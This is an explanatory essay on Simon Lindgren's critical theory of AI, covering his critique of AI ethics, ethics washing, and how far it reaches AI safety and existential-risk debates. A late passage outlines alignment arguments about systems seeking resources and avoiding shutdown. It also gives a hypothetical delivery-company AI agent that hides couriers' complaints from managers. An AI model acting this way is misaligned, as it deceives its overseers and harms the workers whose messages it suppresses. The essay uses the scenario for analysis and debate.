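# Simon Lindgren's Critique of AI Ethics, AI Safety and Existential Risk

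## Lindgren's work and his concepts of ideology and assemblage

Simon Lindgren is a professor of sociology at Umeå University in Sweden who studies artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of politics and power. He directs the university's *Centre for Digital Social Research* (DIGSUM), where sociologists work with lawyers, economists, psychologists and others on digital technology. On his staff page, Umeå University's *Simon Lindgren*, he describes his subject as politics, power and resistance, which he studies partly through computer analysis of texts and social networks. Most of his argument about AI appears in two books. He wrote *Critical Theory of AI* (2023) and edited the *Handbook of Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a 940-page collection of 76 chapters. He wrote only the handbook's introduction and, with the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, a chapter on the belief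 that AI can solve social problems, while the other 74 chapters present the views of his contributors.

Lindgren argues that the debate about AI has become too narrow. According to the publisher's summary of his book, social analysis risks shrinking to "ethics", "responsibility" and "fairness". He accepts that these matter, but he wants to start from power and conflict rather than from the technology, which is the starting point of an "AI first" approach. He and his Umeå colleague Jonny Holmström had made much the same case in *A Social Science Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They noted that the scientists who build AI also do most of the research on it, and so tend to ask whether a system is efficient, adequate or responsible. They wanted social scientists to go "far past issues of mere usability, fairness, and responsibility", while the evaluation of particular systems continued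 alongside this wider research.

This argument involves several related fields. AI ethics is the study of AI's moral implications and of how to improve the technology in response, so that AI "empowers rather than controls us", as Waelen (2023) puts it in *A critical approach to AI ethics*. Responsible AI is the principles, procedures and technical methods that organisations use to try to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A common example of failure, included in the World Economic Forum's *Designing AI for humanity* (2025), is a system that is told to cure cancer and does so by eliminating humans. AI safety is the broader work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's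 prospects.

Lindgren writes mostly about ethics and responsible AI. None of the eight chapter titles in *Critical Theory of AI* mentions safety or extinction, and "safe" appears in only one of the Handbook's 76 titles, for a chapter on women's rights and the United Nations. Titles are weak evidence of content, but they show what he and his contributors emphasize.

### Critical theory and Lindgren's sources

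Critical theory is social theory that studies power and domination in order to help change them. It began with the Frankfurt School, a group of German philosophers and sociologists that formed between the world wars. According to Rudolph (2024), in *Book review of Lindgren, Simon (Ed., 2023). Handbook of critical studies*, the group's leader, Max Horkheimer, wanted a radical analysis of present social and economic conditions that would help to free people and build a world that meets human needs. Critical theorists therefore do not aim to be neutral between those who dominate and the people they dominate.

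Lindgren later adopted a more detailed test in *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research* (2024), written with Ericson and Dobbe. The paper borrows six criteria from the media theorist Christian Fuchs: a critical ethics, critique of domination and exploitation, dialectical reason (reasoning that works through a society's contradictions), critique of ideology, critique of the political economy (who owns and who profits), and a connection to political struggle. It then surveys Critical AI Studies, the field that studies AI through power, inequality and political economy. The three researchers collected 300 articles and used machine-learning software to group them by vocabulary. Capitalism and class dominated two clusters, 95 articles in all, while gender and to some extent race appeared across the whole field. Because the search terms already included words like "capitalism" and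 "Marx", the survey cannot show how common such topics are in research on AI generally. The paper does give a fair idea of where Lindgren stands, since the three say they regard the Marxist strand as crucial and want it in the mainstream. He has also presented critical theory as common ground for researchers from different disciplines, for example at Umeå University's *TAIGA Seminar on Critical Theory and AI with Simon Lindgren* (2025).

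Lindgren takes from the Frankfurt School the idea that technology belongs to an economic order and that people can change both. He writes that technology "is not an autonomous force" (quoted in Ove Christensen's review *Algorithmic capitalism*, 2023). On this view, an executive who announces that AI will transform work whether anyone likes it or not is making a political move, because the announcement strengthens those who sell the technology against those who would have to adapt to it.

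Lindgren takes the link between power and knowledge from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, for whom power works partly by settling what counts as true. For instance, when psychiatrists establish a diagnosis as scientific fact, it changes what patients may do and how they see themselves. Lindgren writes that "discourse is power and knowledge embedded in language and social practice". A credit score that marks someone as a bad risk works in a similar way once bank staff act on it.

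Louis Althusser, a French Marxist, explained how ideology forms people by addressing them, a process he called interpellation. In his example, a policeman shouts "Hey, you there!" and a passer-by, by turning round, accepts the role of the person addressed. This depends little on what the passer-by believes. Similarly, a delivery app that calls its couriers independent partners encourages them to act like small businesses, even those who know they have a boss.

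Lindgren's view that people and tools act together comes from Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science. In Latour's example, a man and a gun together can do and want things that neither could alone. Lindgren and Holmström also take up Latour's idea of delegation. When engineers hand tasks over to machines, they also hand over what Latour calls "values, duties, and ethics". For example, a mechanical door closer does a porter's job, but if its spring is too stiff, it keeps out children and the frail.

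It is less clear how much agency this gives the machine. Lindgren and Holmström want researchers to treat technological and human actors "on equal terms", yet they also hold that AI systems carry human intentions and depend on people. The two positions are compatible if "actor" means only something that affects what others do. But Kajava and Sawhney, in a chapter of Lindgren's own Handbook that Rudolph describes, recommend dropping "agency" and "autonomy" from discussions of AI because the words draw attention away from the humans who create, deploy and oversee the systems.

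### AI as an assemblage

Lindgren combines these ideas mainly by defining AI as an assemblage, a web of machines, people, firms, laws, labour and ideas, rather than a separate tool that society uses well or badly. The term goes back to the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Lindgren also draws on Foucault's "apparatus", a similar web of institutions, buildings, laws, sciences and moral beliefs. On this account, humans and AI are both parts of a larger "machinery", which is social life.

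Carrigan (2023), in *How do we visualise an assemblage?*, points to the pages where Lindgren discusses how describing something as an assemblage can make the people in it hard to see. Lindgren quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who worried that such talk obscures the people who debate the models, clean the data and tune the parameters. He then quotes the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who imagines algorithms as huge networked boxes "with hundreds of hands reaching into them" and constantly swapping parts.

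In a hypothetical case, a warehouse company buys software to rank job applicants. The vendor fits a statistical model to the records of the company's last 1,000 hires, counting anyone who stayed at least a year as a success. The model estimates each new applicant's chance of staying that long, and recruiters interview the top fifth.

Someone who sees the software as a tool will ask how well it works. If 70% of the men in the records stayed for a year but only 50% of the women did, the model will probably rank women lower. An auditor can find the gap, and an engineer can reduce it, for example by making the software select the same share of men and women. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation. These are sensible concerns, and responsible AI has methods for addressing them.

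Someone who sees the software as part of an assemblage will ask why the women left. Perhaps managers changed the shifts at a day's notice and the changes clashed with childcare. In that case, the company recorded its own working conditions as a fact about its workers, and the model bases its predictions on that record. Ericson and colleagues write more generally that, by inferring future performance from past data, AI strengthens existing power relations and embeds them in technical infrastructure, where people may find them harder to counter. The engineer's correction may get more women interviews, but for jobs they will soon have to quit because the shifts haven't changed.

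The wider view raises other questions. Who decided that a good worker is one who stays, and would a union have chosen the same measure? Who cleaned the records, and for what pay? Can an applicant refuse the ranking in a town where every large employer uses the same vendor? Foucault's point applies once recruiters treat a score of 0.4 as knowledge about a person. Althusser's point applies once applicants learn to present themselves as the sort of person who scores well.

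An auditor is still needed, since a company with humane shifts could buy a model that predicts badly. An assemblage also has no obvious boundary, which is a weakness of the concept. Almost anything connects to the ranking somehow, and the concept doesn't help in deciding which connection matters most. Lindgren needs his political economy, with its attention to ownership and profit, to decide that.

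### AI as an empty signifier and as myth

Because AI in this sense includes so much, people will disagree about what the word covers. In his introduction to the Handbook, which Rudolph quotes, Lindgren calls AI an "empty signifier" and the subject of "evolving wars of definitions". An empty signifier is a word or other sign with so little fixed content that rival groups can fill it with their own meaning. The phrase comes from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who had in mind words like "order" and "the people". A vendor may call a simple statistical model "AI" because the label sells. A minister may use the word to mean a plan for economic growth, and a safety researcher may mean a future system more capable than any human. Nobody can judge a claim such as "AI will end poverty" without knowing which systems the speaker means and who will control them. Lindgren's point is about the word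 "AI", and it does not establish how capable particular models are, which researchers can measure.

For Lindgren, ideology often consists of myth. "AI is driven by myths that animate it as magic", he writes in another passage that Rudolph quotes, and he finds the myth-making in marketing, conferences, business manifestos and overblown news reports. A myth in this sense is a story, not necessarily wholly false, that people repeat and act out until a choice looks inevitable. *Beyond AI Solutionism*, an Umeå University talk with the same title as the chapter by Lindgren and Dignum, gives as examples the myths that the spread of AI is inevitable and that AI can solve anything once someone takes care of the side effects. Critics use "solutionism" for the belief that social problems have technical solutions of this kind.

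Lindgren sometimes connects the myth with machines that do not work. In an article, he, Ericson and Dobbe accuse corporate marketing of mystifying "these systems' poor functioning", a description that has become less accurate as AI systems have improved. The argument about inevitability does not depend on this claim, because even if a machine works superbly, it is still an open question who should own it and whether a given employer, school or army should use it.

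### Ideology behind AI and ideology within AI

For Lindgren, ideology covers ideas and practices that hide existing power relations or make them look natural. *Critical Theory of AI* has one chapter on "Ideology behind AI" and another on "Ideology within AI".

The ideology behind AI is the set of beliefs that lead people to develop, fund and buy it. According to Christensen, the main one is an Enlightenment story in which new technology moves history forward and upward. Lindgren answers that "the tech industry has always tended to serve existing power relations", however much it celebrates disruption. Christensen lists what this story leaves out, including the energy that computing consumes, badly paid workers in the global South who give feedback to image-recognition programs, and couriers and drivers with minimal rights.

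Ideology within AI consists of the values that designers and data put into a system's categories, goals and criteria for success. The warehouse company's one-year rule is an example. Lindgren and Holmström cite an older one, the political theorist Langdon Winner's account of New York overpasses that discouraged buses and so kept poorer and non-white residents off the parkways. Scholars have since disputed that history, but it illustrates how a physical structure can embody a social value. Lindgren also cites Yarden Katz's book *Artificial Whiteness*, which presents AI as a "technology of whiteness" that serves the logic of white supremacy. This claim is much broader than saying that a particular system treats Black applicants unfairly, and examples of biased systems would not be enough to prove it.

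The distinction matters because studying the beliefs behind AI and the values within a system requires different evidence. A researcher can learn about the beliefs by reading manifestos and tracing funding, but can identify the values only by examining the system's data, design and results. The beliefs and values can also differ, as when the managers of the warehouse sincerely believe in equal opportunity but use a ranking that reproduces their shift rota.

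Birhane and colleagues, whose study Ericson and colleagues took as a partial model, analysed 100 much-cited papers from leading machine-learning conferences. Only 15% of the papers linked the work to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The most prominent values were performance, generalisation, quantification and efficiency. This is good evidence of what researchers value, or at least what they think reviewers value, but it doesn't show how far those values shape the finished products.

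### False consciousness or circulating values

Christensen, who calls the book very good, objects that Lindgren uses "ideology" in two senses. In some places it means false consciousness, the Marxist idea that the ruling class's picture of society deceives people. In others it means the values that circulate along with knowledge and power, an idea Christensen traces to Foucault.

The idea of false consciousness is hard to reconcile with Foucault. A critic who diagnoses false consciousness claims to know what the deceived have got wrong, but for Foucault no critic can speak from a position outside power, because the critic's truths also come out of relations of power. Christensen sees a related conflict in Lindgren's use of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who believes people can reach shared truths through reasoned conversation.

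The objection looks correct, but it may be less damaging than it seems. Lindgren could give up any general theory of deception and make his accusations one at a time. For example, he could argue that a company said adoption was inevitable, that it was not, and that the company gained because people believed it. This would require evidence about one statement, not a privileged view of society. Althusser offers another answer, because interpellation works through what people do and does not require anyone to be fooled. By Christensen's account, however, the book does not present the two senses as conflicting.

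Much of Lindgren's wider case depends on which sense of ideology he means. The charge that firms use ethical language to hide their interests requires something close to false consciousness, because the language must mislead somebody about those interests. So does calling inevitability a myth, if "myth" means an untrue story. But the claim that a hiring model carries its makers' priorities requires only that values circulate. The same is true of the claim that words like "bias" and "fairness" steer researchers towards some questions and away from others, which could happen even if everyone involved were honest and well informed.

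The same distinction applies to criticisms of talk about human extinction, although this extends Lindgren's theory beyond his main subject. Critics who say that such talk fools the public into neglecting present harms are claiming that people have the wrong priorities, so they need to argue about how large the risk is. The criticism that it gives authority to certain laboratories and experts concerns the circulation of values, and could be right whether the risk is large or nil.

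## Why Lindgren thinks ethics and responsible AI leave power untouched

Lindgren's case against AI ethics comes down to four claims:

1. The harms of AI come largely from social and economic relations, such as who owns the systems and who has to work under them.
2. People who write ethics principles or fairness tests start from a system and take its existence as given. This is the "AI first" view.
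3. Their work therefore corrects faults in the system and leaves those relations as they were.
4. The firms that build and sell AI gain from this, because they can show improvement without giving up control.

The claim about harms follows from Lindgren's view that technology belongs to an economic order. In *Algorithmic capitalism*, Christensen reports Lindgren's conclusion that demanding ethical AI is not enough, because AI has systematic links to a particular kind of society and contributes to "algorithmic oppression". Ericson and colleagues give the examples of Amazon's warehouses and gig-economy firms, which use AI to regiment work, and of the few, mostly American companies that dominate AI research and development and gain still more wealth and power from it. In these cases AI is working as intended, as is a scheduling system that a company buys to get more work out of each shift.

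Ericson and colleagues support the claim about ethics by quoting Caroline Bassett and Ben Roberts, who contributed to Lindgren's Handbook. Bassett and Roberts hold that responsible AI "seeks to build acceptance for AI decision making" by adding good practice to the technology. They say its practitioners aim for some kind of racial or gender equity but "hardly ever class", and call the result a technical solution to problems that are partly social.

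Suppose a delivery app sets its couriers' pay by algorithm. An auditor finds that it offers €5 a delivery in one district and €4 for the same work in another, where most couriers are immigrants. The company could end the disparity by paying everyone €4. It could also publish the formula, put a named manager in charge of it and delete the personal data it doesn't need. It would then do well on fairness, transparency, responsibility and privacy, but the couriers as a group would earn less and still have no say in the rate. An ethicist may well object that €4 is unjust, but that objection is about wages and bargaining, where Lindgren wants the discussion to begin.

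The argument is weakest where it moves from the "AI first" view to the conclusion that ethics leaves social relations alone. Someone who starts by examining a system need not accept it. Christian Herzog, in one of the papers that Ericson and colleagues collected, warns against the premature use of artificial moral agents (machines that make moral decisions). An auditor can likewise recommend that a company scrap its software. Correcting a system can also shift some power. If the delivery company has to publish its pay formula, the couriers' union can work out how much the company would save by cutting the rate. So the conclusion is true of some ethics work, and critics have to show it case by case.

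This charge is usually called depoliticisation, which means treating a conflict over power and interests as a technical or moral matter on which everyone can agree. In the example, a dispute over pay becomes a search for an error in a formula. The word fits Lindgren's argument, but he does not use it in the summary of his book or in the article with Ericson and Dobbe. In the summary, he writes of social analysis "getting scaled down".

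Other critics use related words, sometimes in different senses. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, wants ethicists to become more political. Parviainen, of Tampere University in Finland, uses "politicization" critically, to describe large technology companies' efforts to harness AI ethics for their own rhetoric.

### The words "bias" and "fairness"

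Lindgren is also suspicious of the vocabulary of responsible AI. He, Ericson and Dobbe write that "bias" and "fairness" can have "a somewhat corporate connotation" for critical theorists, and cite his book in support.

In statistics, bias is systematic error, which implies a correct value. Describing discrimination as bias therefore suggests that a correct output exists and that an engineer can restore it. Ericson and colleagues argue that a one-sided emphasis on bias can make far-reaching social problems look like "mere glitches to be adjusted". They want critics to examine what Peter Bloom, another Handbook contributor, calls the "entrenched social values" behind the error.

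They suggest that writers treat "fairness" as a universal value that needs little analysis or definition. But a delivery company may think a pay rate is fair if it is the same for everyone, while its couriers may think it is fair only if they can live on it.

This suspicion is reasonable, but it leaves out how useful a measured gap can be outside engineering. A courier can take the difference between €5 and €4 to a court, a newspaper or a union meeting, and can prove it much more easily than a general claim about capitalism. Whether talk of bias narrows a debate probably depends on who has the figures and what they do with them.

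### The study of 300 papers

In their survey of Critical AI Studies, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren also give figures on who uses these words. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for titles, abstracts and keywords that combined a term for AI, machine learning or data science with one such as "social justice", "queer", "feminis-", "racis-", "capitalis-" or "marx-". They also accepted the phrase "critical AI studies" by itself.

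The search returned 1,212 results. Ericson did most of the filtering and removed items that only mentioned AI in passing, used it as a research tool or treated it as a purely technical subject. About 380 remained. The team could download 309 of these and excluded nine that were mainly in languages other than English, which left 300 papers with about 2.6 million words.

The researchers then used a program called doc2vec to turn each paper into a list of 300 numbers, so that papers with similar vocabulary had similar lists. They used these lists to sort the papers into six clusters. They chose six because the resulting plot was easy to read and seemed to explain something, and they note that papers near the border between clusters can switch when the procedure is repeated.

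Two clusters dealt with gender, one mainly through AI bias and the other through feminist ideas about the body. Another combined law and policy with robotics. The researchers thought a fourth resembled mainstream AI ethics and judged it the "least critical" of the six. Of the last two, one centred on capital and labour and the other on surveillance, power and subjectivity. The researchers then compared the vocabulary of the 95 papers in these two clusters with that of the other 205.

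| Word or stem | Average uses per paper, 95 papers on capital, labour and surveillance | Average uses per paper, other 205 papers |
|---|---|---|
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |
| justice | 3.75 | 8.39 |
| discriminat- | 2.83 | 4.50 |
| inequality | 1.89 | 1.20 |
| capitalis- | 16.05 | 3.71 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| solidari- | 0.50 | 0.19 |

"Bias" is about four and a half times as common outside the group as inside it, and "fairness" is five times as common. Words for capitalism are more than four times as common inside the group than outside. Ericson and colleagues suggest that scholars of class and capitalism may avoid "bias" because it has come to stand for a simplified, individualistic view of justice.

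The figures are good evidence that the field has separate vocabularies, but some difference was guaranteed because the clusters were based on word use. The researchers acknowledge this and focus on the size of the gaps. The search terms probably widened those gaps, since "social justice" and "capitalis-" are likely to bring in papers from different traditions. A few papers that use a word hundreds of times can also raise a cluster's average.

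A more serious problem for Lindgren's argument is that counting a word can't show how a writer uses it. When the researchers looked more closely at the papers that used corporate terms, they found that many used them critically. James Steinhoff, for example, writes that corporate AI ethics tries to reconcile capitalist production with ethics. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice", also in the collection, joins in its title the two subjects that Lindgren fears are becoming separate. To show that ethics work depoliticises, someone would have to read the papers on bias and check whether they leave out ownership and labour. Better still, a researcher could follow fairness projects inside companies and see which questions managers stopped asking.

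The three researchers also did a rough count of AI publications in the social sciences and humanities. Only 330 of 49,254, or 0.7%, mentioned Marx or capitalism in their titles, abstracts or keywords. This somewhat supports the complaint that social analysis of AI has become narrow. But many of the publications only use AI to study something else, and a scholar can write about power without using either word.

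Ericson and colleagues see risks in both kinds of critical research. When researchers add ideas about race or gender to a project that mainly aims to advance AI, that aim may suppress the deeper criticism. Marxist papers on AI may develop concepts at the expense of evidence and practical use.

### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using ethical language to improve a reputation or avoid binding rules. According to van Maanen, many technology companies publish ethics guidelines to "wash away" concerns about their policies. Parviainen links the practice to self-regulation meant to resist new laws, and describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies buy from university ethics labs.

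The 2024 article quotes Markus Furendal and Karim Jebari, who write that corporate initiatives are "sometimes accused" of ethics washing, that is, of staving off regulation and pushing aside issues that do not suit the company. Lindgren and his co-authors quote this as an example of the criticism they found, and they do not investigate any company themselves.

A company can benefit from ethics work even when everyone involved is sincere. A company may also publish principles it has no intention of keeping, but to show such deception a critic would need evidence such as broken promises, internal documents or records of lobbying against rules the company praises in public. Mühlhoff (2025) makes an argument of the first kind in the closing chapter of *The Ethics of AI*, the *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*. He writes that work on bias and fairness ends up as "bug-fixing services to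 the industry" unless it confronts the link between automated injustice and profit. He adds that academics often do this work for free, when the industry should be doing it.

Still, a repair can be worthwhile even if a company profits from it, as car makers do from better brakes. Critics also need to show that ethics work replaces something more valuable, such as a law, a strong union or a decision not to use the system. This is hard to test because nobody knows what would have happened without the guidelines. Ethics work could even make such measures more likely, since employees and journalists can hold a company to a public promise, and a regulator may later adopt a fairness test that began as a voluntary one.

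### An ethics that studies power

The philosopher Rosalie Waelen rejects the sharp division between ethics and critical theory. Waelen wrote a chapter in Lindgren's Handbook and reviewed his *Critical Theory of AI* for *AI & Society* in 2025, according to the publication list on the University of Bonn's *Dr Rosalie Waelen* (2025). The chapter argues that AI ethics and critical theory have similar aims, because both diagnose what is wrong in order to free and empower people.

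Waelen argues more broadly that AI ethics is itself a critical theory, and interprets its usual principles in terms of power. Transparency and privacy give people the power to act, by letting them find out how a decision about them was made and control their own information. Justice, responsibility and trust are meant to keep the power that others have over people within acceptable limits. A courier who can read the pay formula gains a little power to act, and a manager who must answer for unfair dismissals has a little less power over the couriers.

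The argument shows that ethical principles have something to do with power, but not that the people who apply them confront those who hold it. The delivery company can use a consent form to respect a courier's control over personal data and still set the rate alone. Waelen accepts part of this criticism, noting that ethicists usually leave their concern with power implicit and that a list of principles works like a checklist, which gives too little attention to social and political context. Waelen proposes a power analysis, in which ethicists ask how a technology limits what people are free and able to do.

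The principles that organisations choose also give Lindgren some support. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI guidelines and found transparency in 73 and justice or fairness in 68. Solidarity, the principle closest to Lindgren's concerns, was the rarest of the eleven in the comparison, appearing in only six sets. Waelen takes solidarity to mean that those who profit most from AI should share the gains with those most vulnerable to it, such as workers who lose their jobs.

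Mühlhoff agrees with much of Lindgren's diagnosis. He thinks AI ethics has reached an impasse because ethicists treat it as a branch of applied ethics and largely ignore power. In his view, they face accusations of ethics washing and have no means of confronting the concentration of power in the AI industry. But he wants to change ethics, not abandon it. In his method, ethicists begin with critique, asking how the present idea of AI came about, whose interests it serves, who is heard and what business model is behind a product. Then they make judgements, including about how the state should regulate the technology. He insists that ethicists do the critique themselves rather than leave it to critical theorists, because it should teach them to question their own assumptions.

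This would answer Lindgren's main objection, since an ethicist using the method would ask whether the delivery company should be able to set the rate alone. However, Mühlhoff says he hopes to engage sympathetic readers more than to win over sceptics by argument. That is a limitation in an ethics meant to lead to regulation, because the law will also bind people who reject his account of digital capitalism, and they are entitled to reasons.

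Asaro (2023), in *Politicizing Data*, is more doubtful about examining power through ethics, particularly an ethics that starts from individual responsibility. The couriers' low pay may result from the choices of investors, managers, lawmakers and customers who like cheap delivery, and perhaps none of them individually did anything very wrong. Mühlhoff answers that responsibility for AI can be collective, and that people exercise it mainly through politics.

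Some of the disagreement is about what "AI ethics" covers. Lindgren's criticism is largely right if the term means lists of principles and fairness tests, and Waelen and Mühlhoff accept much of it, but it is too broad if the term includes any moral inquiry into AI. Van Maanen notes that some scholars have warned against turning criticism of ethics washing into a rejection of ethics itself.

According to Rudolph, Lindgren says in his introduction to the Handbook that researchers in critical AI studies may find "ethical AI" and "responsible AI" insufficiently critical, but that the challenge for critical theory is to improve AI ethics, not simply to criticise it. His contributors disagree about how much of AI ethics is worth keeping. Albert and Delano call much research on AI ethics "shallow and unspecific", while Resseguier defends the lasting value of ideals such as dignity, fairness and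 privacy.

The concession commits Lindgren to some standard for telling better ethics from worse, because a critical theorist can't improve AI ethics without one. An account of who holds power doesn't supply that standard. Someone who objects to the €4 rate because the company imposed it still has to explain why imposing it was wrong, and that explanation is an ethical argument.

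## How far the critique reaches AI safety and existential risk

Lindgren has said little about superintelligence, extinction or AI safety, and he does not seem to have taken a public position on whether AI could escape human control. Lindgren and Holmström touch on the subject twice in their 2020 article, each time citing a work without discussing its argument. They cite *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that machines more capable than people could destroy humanity, as an example of researchers starting to address AI's "real-life quandaries". They also cite *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, for the modest point that developers can learn from working with social scientists.

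Ericson and colleagues open their 2024 article by complaining about "self-proclaimed futurologists" who build unjustified hype, but they never mention extinction or superintelligence. Simon Lindgren's Bluesky posts from March 2024 to June 2025 are mostly about new publications and vacancies. In December 2024 he shared a debate piece he had written with Jason Tucker and Virginia Dignum about the risk that Sweden's AI roadmap would neglect the social sciences and humanities. The Lindgren who signed a 2023 Swedish statement against pausing AI research is Helena Lindgren, a computer scientist also at Umeå University.

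Some contributors to his Handbook come a little closer to a critique of existential risk. Rudolph quotes Kendra Albert and Maggie Delano's complaint that research on AI ethics dwells on "hypothetical or abstract potential harms" and neglects the effects on particular groups, though they are criticising ethics research, not talk of extinction. Dejan Grba, an artist who wrote the Handbook's chapter on AI art, has criticised existential-risk studies in separate work. Grba (2025) holds that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work) feeds both academic studies of existential hazards and the rhetoric of companies and pundits. Readers who want a critique of existential risk in Lindgren's own terms have to construct one from his theory.

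### The argument his theory supports

The reconstruction starts from Lindgren's claim that technology is not an autonomous force and that people who talk as if it were strengthen those who control it. The next step comes from Bareis and Ackerl, who write in a 2026 paper in *AI and Ethics* that existential-risk positions discuss AI "as a potentially autonomous agent" that might seize critical infrastructure or even control of humanity. Describing AI this way makes the machine the actor and obscures the role of the board that commissioned it, the investors who paid for it and the ministry that bought it. Talk of extinction therefore draws attention away from the power these people hold now. Only the first step is Lindgren's own; the others are inferences from his theory, and he might reject them.

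James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this case openly in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay for *Noema* magazine. He argues that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and biased systems into puzzles about consciousness and control. Executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment and little regulation. He distrusts the word "alignment" much as Lindgren distrusts "bias", because using it assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical. He also notes that forecasts tend to put AGI five to 20 years away, close enough to justify spending now but far enough off to postpone accountability.

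His evidence that governments have followed this lead is mixed. He points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and civil rights but placed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models, and that Britain set up a taskforce on extreme risks. But those requirements applied to the companies he accuses, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. O'Sullivan also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

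Lindgren concedes more than his tone suggests. He grants that people who worried early about superintelligence clarified questions of control and long-term risk through their abstract reasoning. Like many people who fear extinction from AI, he also wants to require developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and to set international limits on the most dangerous research.

### The alignment reply

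In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Olle Häggström (2026) defends the view that Lindgren criticizes. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, wrote the essay for general readers of the Swedish magazine *Opulens*, under a title saying that AI development must be curbed as soon as possible. He begins with geopolitical tension, right-wing populism and climate change, which suggests that he doesn't think extinction is the only problem worth discussing.

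People who share his worry argue that a modern AI system may end up with a goal its developers did not intend. Developers train the system by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing its goals line by line, so it may learn something that only resembled the intended goal in the cases they tested. Greater intelligence would not correct this, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal whatever the goal is. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable enough system would have a reason to acquire these things. (O'Sullivan lists both ideas under their usual names, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence.) If the system can also plan better than people can, its makers may be unable to correct it, whether they are a company, a state or a workers' cooperative.

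People dispute every step in this chain of conditional claims. Training might produce goals that are sloppy but not dangerous, and having a reason to acquire resources is far from having the ability to overpower humanity. But the chain does not require AI to be an autonomous force in the sense that Lindgren rejects. He denies that technology develops by its own logic, independently of owners, budgets and laws. That is compatible with alignment researchers' claim that a finished system might act in ways its operators cannot stop. Similarly, a dam may burst because its owners neglected maintenance, and they still cannot stop the water once it has burst.

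Lindgren's theory allows for AI that acts in ways its makers didn't intend. He and Holmström quote the sociologists Michel Callon and John Law, who say that non-humans "intervene actively to push action in unexpected directions", and themselves add that AI shapes society "not necessarily in the ways envisioned by its creators". They also call AI systems "human-dependent rather than completely autonomous", but they were writing in 2020, partly about social-media bots, and their reason was that AI embodies its makers' intentions and values. That explains where a system's aims come from, but training may not preserve the makers' intentions.

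The delivery company in the earlier example shows that resolving one concern can leave the other in place. Suppose the company hands its pay formula to an AI agent and tells it to minimise the cost of each delivery. The agent learns that complaints lead managers to raise pay, so it starts hiding couriers' messages from them. Lindgren would ask who chose the goal and why the couriers had no say in it. An alignment researcher would ask why the agent hid messages when nobody had told it to. Giving the couriers a vote on the goal would address Lindgren's concern, but the agent might still use deception to pursue the goal they chose. If the agent were perfectly obedient, the alignment problem would be solved, but the company would still set the pay rate without the couriers.

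So the reconstructed argument works against the common, careless talk about what "AI" will do to us, but not against careful versions of the alignment argument.

### Who gains from the warning

In *The threat of a hostile AI turns into a PR stunt*, the environmental historian Adam Wickberg (2023) wrote that only the technology companies profit from the image of a dangerous superintelligence. Even if he is right, their profit is not evidence for or against the danger. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from fear of burglary, but people still have to look at crime figures to find out how common burglary is.

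A speaker's interests matter when their testimony is the only evidence. If a chief executive says that AGI is five years away and gives no reasons, listeners should remember that the company is raising money. But companies also have a reason not to give warnings, since a warning that helps attract investors may also attract regulators, and some of the people who give warnings don't sell AI.

A forecast also doesn't show that the forecaster wants the thing to happen. Lindgren and Holmström wrote that AI agents "will unavoidably become increasingly interwoven in our society", in areas up to and including warfare, but they weren't promoting that outcome. Their sentence is in tension with Lindgren's later criticism of inevitability as a myth, and it suggests that critics should read safety researchers just as charitably.

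A better version of the complaint is that people who fear extinction leave capitalism out of the explanation. Carrigan (2023), in *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse*, was struck by how the physicist Max Tegmark avoided the subject in an interview. That may be a fair criticism of the interview. Yet in the same year Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which blamed an "out-of-control race" between AI laboratories. Häggström's title also refers to a reckless race. Competition between firms is an economic cause. Rudolph reports that Ashlin Lee and colleagues make a similar diagnosis in Lindgren's Handbook, arguing that the AI arms race encourages companies to develop insufficiently vetted systems and that the resulting harms fall disproportionately on marginalised groups.

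Safety writers often treat the race between AI laboratories as a coordination problem, in which each would slow down if it could trust the others to do the same. A critical theorist using Lindgren's political economy could first ask what the laboratories are racing for, and why so few companies own the computing power needed to take part.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them along with Altman, and he returned while board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of saving humanity gives way when it conflicts with the interests of capital. If so, anyone who relies on a company's internal checks to prevent a catastrophe needs to know who funds the company and what the funders can do when those checks get in their way.

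### Does talk of extinction distract?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Torben Swoboda and colleagues, 2026) calls the central accusation the Distraction Argument and treats it as one of three common objections that had received wide media coverage but little careful academic treatment. The argument needs at least two premises: that attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and that the risk of extinction is not serious enough to justify the loss. The first is an empirical claim, and the second depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which no theory of ideology can settle.

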